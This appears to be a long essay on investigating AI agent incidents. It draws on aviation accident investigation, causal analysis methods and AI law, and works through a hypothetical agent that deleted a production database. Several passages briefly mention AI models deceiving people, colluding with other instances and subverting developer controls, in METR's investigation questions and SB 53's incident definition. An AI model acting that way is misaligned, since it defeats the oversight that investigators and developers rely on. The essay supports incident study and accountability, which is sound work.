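In March 1991, United Airlines Flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs. Its recorder had no data on the rudder, and the NTSB closed its first investigation without finding the cause. In 1994 another 737, USAir Flight 427, crashed near Pittsburgh in a similar way. Its recorder held more measurements, but not the positions of the rudder or the pedals that control it. The data were consistent with either a pilot pushing the wrong pedal or a jammed valve moving the rudder against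 the pilot's command. The NTSB took until 1999 to conclude that the valve was the more likely cause, relying partly on simulations and on sounds from the cockpit voice recording.

Here, as in the three gates example, several causal models could have produced the same log. A 1997 US rule greatly increased the number of required measurements, to 88 for airliners built from August 2002. These include the position of the pedals, the force on them and the position of the rudder, so investigators can now compare what the pilot asked for with what the aircraft did.

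Regulators can set such a list in advance because airliners have much the same controls. Agents use very different tools, but most run the same loop of prompt, model output, permission check and tool call, so a regulator could base a list on those steps.

The length of a recording matters too. Cockpit voice recorders originally kept the last 30 minutes, then two hours, and international standards now call for 25 hours on new large airliners. In January 2024 a door panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody stopped the voice recorder in time and it recorded over the event. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel were missing. Boeing could not produce any record of the factory work in which someone had opened the panel, and the factory's security cameras had recorded over their footage. More flight measurements would not have explained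 the missing bolts, because they were left out at the factory months earlier.

### Keeping the investigation apart from the trial

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for accident investigations. Their sole objective is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The annex defines "causes" as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident, and states that identifying them does not imply fault. Chockler and Halpern similarly separate causation from blame.

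The separation affects what people are willing to record and disclose. Annex 13 restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, unless an authority decides that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. In the United States, the NTSB may publish a transcript of the relevant parts of a voice recording but not the audio. Litigants in a damages case can use the NTSB's factual findings as evidence but not its report on probable cause, so the court has to reach its own view on liability from much the same facts.

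### Why-Because Analysis

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, and his colleagues developed Why-Because Analysis in the 1990s, building on David Lewis's account of causation. The analyst starts from the loss and works backward, drawing a graph whose nodes are events and conditions. Every arrow must pass the counterfactual test, which is the but-for test. Every node must pass the completeness test, which requires that the factors with arrows into it together be enough to produce it. If they are not, something is missing from the graph.

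In 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus ran off a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an earth bank. Two people died. The official findings dealt mainly with the crew, the weather and the aircraft. In a well-known analysis, Ladkin and Michael Höhl found that the bank passed the counterfactual test for the damage to the aircraft, but the official list of causes did not include it.

The database's deletion required both the model's command and the gate's release of it, and together these were enough. The release is harder to explain. Either rule 7 or Dana's acceptance was enough to cause it, so neither passes the counterfactual test, but an explanation that leaves out both fails the completeness test.

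The conflict between the two tests shows that the analyst needs to describe the release more precisely. "The gate released the command under rule 7" passes both tests with the rule as a factor and without Dana's acceptance, but the analyst can't write that node without the missing "released by" field. Each arrow in the graph therefore corresponds to a record that someone should have, and an analyst who draws an arrow without evidence has to mark it as an assumption.

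### Leveson's case against the root cause

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks accidents shouldn't be described as chains of events, because the events don't determine where the chain starts. In her view, investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar kind of failure, something they know how to fix, or a person they can blame. The company then fixes only that, and the conditions behind it lead to a different accident.

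She objects to more than the choice of a starting point. Accidents can happen when every component does what its designers specified. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook a brief sensor signal, produced as the legs unfolded, for a landing and shut down the engines too early. Neither the legs nor the software had broken. Chains of events also make failures with a common cause look independent. At the Bhopal chemical plant in 1984, several safety systems that might have limited the gas leak were out of service. Years of cost-cutting by the plant's owners had weakened all of them, but an analyst can list them as separate barriers that were unlikely to fail together.

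Leveson's own method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), treats safety as a problem of control. Investigators draw the control structure, which shows who or what was supposed to keep each part of the system within limits, what instructions these controllers could give and what feedback they received. They ask why each controller's decisions seemed adequate at the time. They then look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor coordination or eroded safeguards, and recommend changes to it without naming a root cause.

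Applied to the deleted database, the method leads to records that an agent's trace would never contain. The explanations in the table are invented.

| Control | Why it might have seemed adequate | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Nobody had reported a wrong label for two years | Error reports and audits |
| Rule 7 | Its author relied on the registry to keep production databases off the list | The request for the rule and its review |
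| Approval | Dana thought that the gate had already checked the target | Training material and past prompts |
| Guard program | It had blocked so many harmless jobs that someone switched it off | The change request and the count of false alarms |

One reply to Leveson is that a structural causal model is not limited to a chain of physical events. Its variables can stand for budgets, policies and organizations. Let B be 1 if managers cut the time for database maintenance. Suppose that the cut led staff both to stop checking labels and to write a broad rule that saved them from answering requests:

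L = B

P = B

M = L

D = M AND (P OR A)

Without the budget cut (B = 0), the label would have been right and the AI model would not have issued the command. The cut is therefore a but-for cause of the loss, although rule 7 alone is not. The causal model also includes the common origin that Leveson says chains of events hide. It can represent feedback by using separate variables for different times, as in the careless camper example.

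This reply answers the objection that causal models must leave organizations out, but it does not help anyone find B, and an investigator who starts from the trace may never think of it. Some of the conditions that interest Leveson are also hard to turn into variables. "Managers cut the maintenance budget" describes a decision that someone could have made differently, but "the company had a poor safety culture" does not specify what would have been different, so nobody can say what would have followed. CAST is more useful than a causal model for finding candidate causes, and less useful for testing them. Using both requires records of the organization's decisions as well as the agent's runs.

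### What current law requires

| Law | Applies from | What it secures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Formally August 2, 2026 | Reports of serious incidents, and a system left unaltered until authorities know |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Relevant evidence that the defendant holds |
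| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Short reports of critical safety incidents |

According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the August 2, 2026 date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and critical infrastructure. For AI built into products such as medical devices, Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new date as August 2, 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act, which contains the articles on logs. Article 73 is in another chapter, but it concerns high-risk systems, which are defined by rules in Chapter III, so it may have little practical effect until those rules apply.

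#### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system after its sale and supervising its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system.

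An agent that tidies databases for an ordinary company is unlikely to count as high-risk, so these requirements would probably not apply to the loss of "orders". If the database belonged to an electricity network and the agent was one of its safety components, the six-line log would arguably satisfy Article 12. It covers the lookup, the command, both permissions and the result, and the Act does not require the log to record which permission took effect. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. A log with only those fields would identify Dana but would not record what she saw on her screen.

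Article 73 may help the investigator more. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The provider must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If the provider supplied the gate, this requirement would preserve the gate's code, from which an investigator could work out that rule 7 acted first, but it would not stop the customer from correcting the registry that afternoon.

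Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. Ezell and colleagues complained in 2025 that a draft of the EU's code of practice for these providers called for a "root cause analysis" although the EU had not described how to do one. The final code, which companies sign voluntarily, is more specific. It calls for the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. Signatories must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. For the deleted database, these records would help to test whether M = L, but the model's provider would usually have no record of the gate, which belongs to the customer.

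#### Presumptions in the Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone who claims compensation must normally prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected.

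The directive also lets courts presume a defect or causation that the claimant cannot prove. A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product violated mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent such damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume a defect, causation, or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

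The company that lost "orders" could not rely on the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. If Dana had instead bought a home agent that deleted her family photographs, a court could hold the manufacturer liable without learning whether the rule or her click released the command. The manufacturer could argue that the click was her fault, which could reduce her compensation, and both sides would then need a copy of what the screen had shown her.

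This kind of presumption gives companies a reason to keep good records, since a company with a clear log can rebut it. But companies must disclose only the evidence they have, which might tempt them to record less. The directive's recitals partly address this problem by treating a product as noncompliant if it lacks logging that other laws require. The vagueness of Article 12 therefore matters more, because a company that logs the wrong fields may still comply.

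#### Incident reports under SB 53

California's SB 53 covers developers of the largest models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York has adopted the same definition.

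Losing a customer database does not meet this definition. Even if it did, the report would not establish the cause, because the state asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report is meant to alert the government, and the law does not provide for an investigator to collect the logs.

### Proposals for better incident reports and investigations

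Sidhu and colleagues would require considerably more than current law does. Their monitoring guidelines call for records of inputs, outputs, model version and configuration, and a timestamped history of changes that includes tool access and deployment approvals. They also want unauthorized changes to the logs to be detectable. With those records, an investigator could learn when rule 7 appeared and who approved it. The guidelines do not mention recording which permission released a given action, so the investigator would not know the gate's priority unless the configuration showed it.

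The reporting template separates observation from explanation. In one field, reporters describe what the system did and are told to avoid causal explanations. In a later section, they give suspected contributing factors, with boxes for problems such as data, the model, user behavior and governance. They mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. This is sensible for a first report, when nobody has tested anything. For the deleted database, a reporter could honestly tick most of the boxes, and two companies with different gates would submit identical forms. A collection of such reports could show that wrong labels often precede deletions, but not what caused any one deletion.

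Automated records also miss incidents that people notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They also surveyed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents.

On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers should investigate an AI system's tendencies after an incident. According to The Decoder's summary, it contains two groups of questions. The first covers the misbehavior itself: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived people or colluded with other instances, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. The second covers whether particular training runs reinforced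 the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its source.

These questions need different evidence. Complete transcripts can show what the agent did and whether it sent false messages. To find out what it would have done in other circumstances, investigators have to run the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. For the questions about training, METR wants investigators to search the training data for similar incidents and ideally to train versions of the model with parts of the data removed. Like Anthropic's retraining of Mythos 5, training these versions would provide evidence about general causes, not about the original run. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower investigations first to establish basic facts.

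Leveson would probably find the list too narrow. It includes interviews with staff, but focuses mainly on the model's motives and how they arose in training and deployment. A CAST investigation of the Hugging Face attack would give equal weight to the decision to resume the evaluation and to why it seemed reasonable to the people who made it.

### Privacy, secrecy and candor

An agent's prompt can contain customer orders, private emails and passwords, so the records most useful for replaying a failure are also among the most sensitive a company has. Sidhu and colleagues recommend collecting only strictly necessary data and replacing names with pseudonyms, but they acknowledge that this can remove detail an investigator needs. Nobody can be sure before an accident which details will be necessary. Pseudonyms also offer limited protection, because attackers have repeatedly identified people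 in supposedly anonymous data.

In a 2025 copyright case, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, so that The New York Times and other publishers could search them for evidence. The publishers argued that evidence was disappearing. OpenAI objected that the order broke its privacy commitments to users, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that it was a risk to privacy and a troubling precedent. The general preservation duty ended that autumn, but the same conflict between privacy and the need for evidence will arise whenever an injured party needs records that belong partly to other people.

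If logs are kept only briefly, they can be deleted before anyone discovers the incident they record. In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It missed a set of transcripts that it found in August while gathering material for METR. These included the January incident with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A company that deleted its logs after exactly six months, the minimum in the AI Act, would no longer have had the record of that incident. Liability claims can come even later, because the Product Liability Directive gives claimants three years from the time they learn of the damage, the defect and the responsible company, and generally sets an outer limit of ten years after the product went on the market.

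Every stored copy can leak, so keeping everything for ten years would be a poor answer. A company can reduce the conflict by keeping some records longer than others. The entry "released by: rule 7" contains almost no personal data and settles the question about Dana, so the company could safely keep it for years. It could delete full prompts after some months unless someone reports an incident, in which case it would have to keep everything connected with that incident. If nobody notices the harm in time, the prompts will already be gone, so the company should base their retention period on how long such harm usually takes to surface.

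Developers also have a commercial reason to withhold reasoning text, because competitors can train their own models on it. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it cited competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the raw chain of thought from users. But the summaries that users get instead can mislead an investigator, as the replications of the AISI incident showed. Aviation's treatment of voice recordings suggests a compromise in which investigators see the original, the public gets the relevant extracts, and a log records who has had access.

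Companies have begun to accept something like the first part of this. Singh notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access comparable to employees', and that OpenAI supports a proposed federal requirement for independent verification. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic opened its internal systems to METR in October. Under much tighter earlier terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. The reviewers say Anthropic redacted nothing, but readers have to take their word for it.

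A company can also withdraw access it has granted. Singh argues that evaluators need protection when their conclusions are unwelcome. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents. They point out that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. Such a power would stop companies from choosing which records investigators see, but a company that expects its internal messages to reach a court may write fewer of them. Annex 13 addresses this problem by protecting testimony while leaving the recorder's data available.

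Individuals need protection too, because some facts exist only in their memories. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty, though not after an accident or a crime. SB 53 protects employees responsible for critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger, and the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations of it. Neither law gives an approver like Dana similar protection for reporting her own mistake. She could lose her job for telling her employer that she accepted the deletion without reading the database's name, so she may stay silent, and the investigator may never learn how little the screen helped her.
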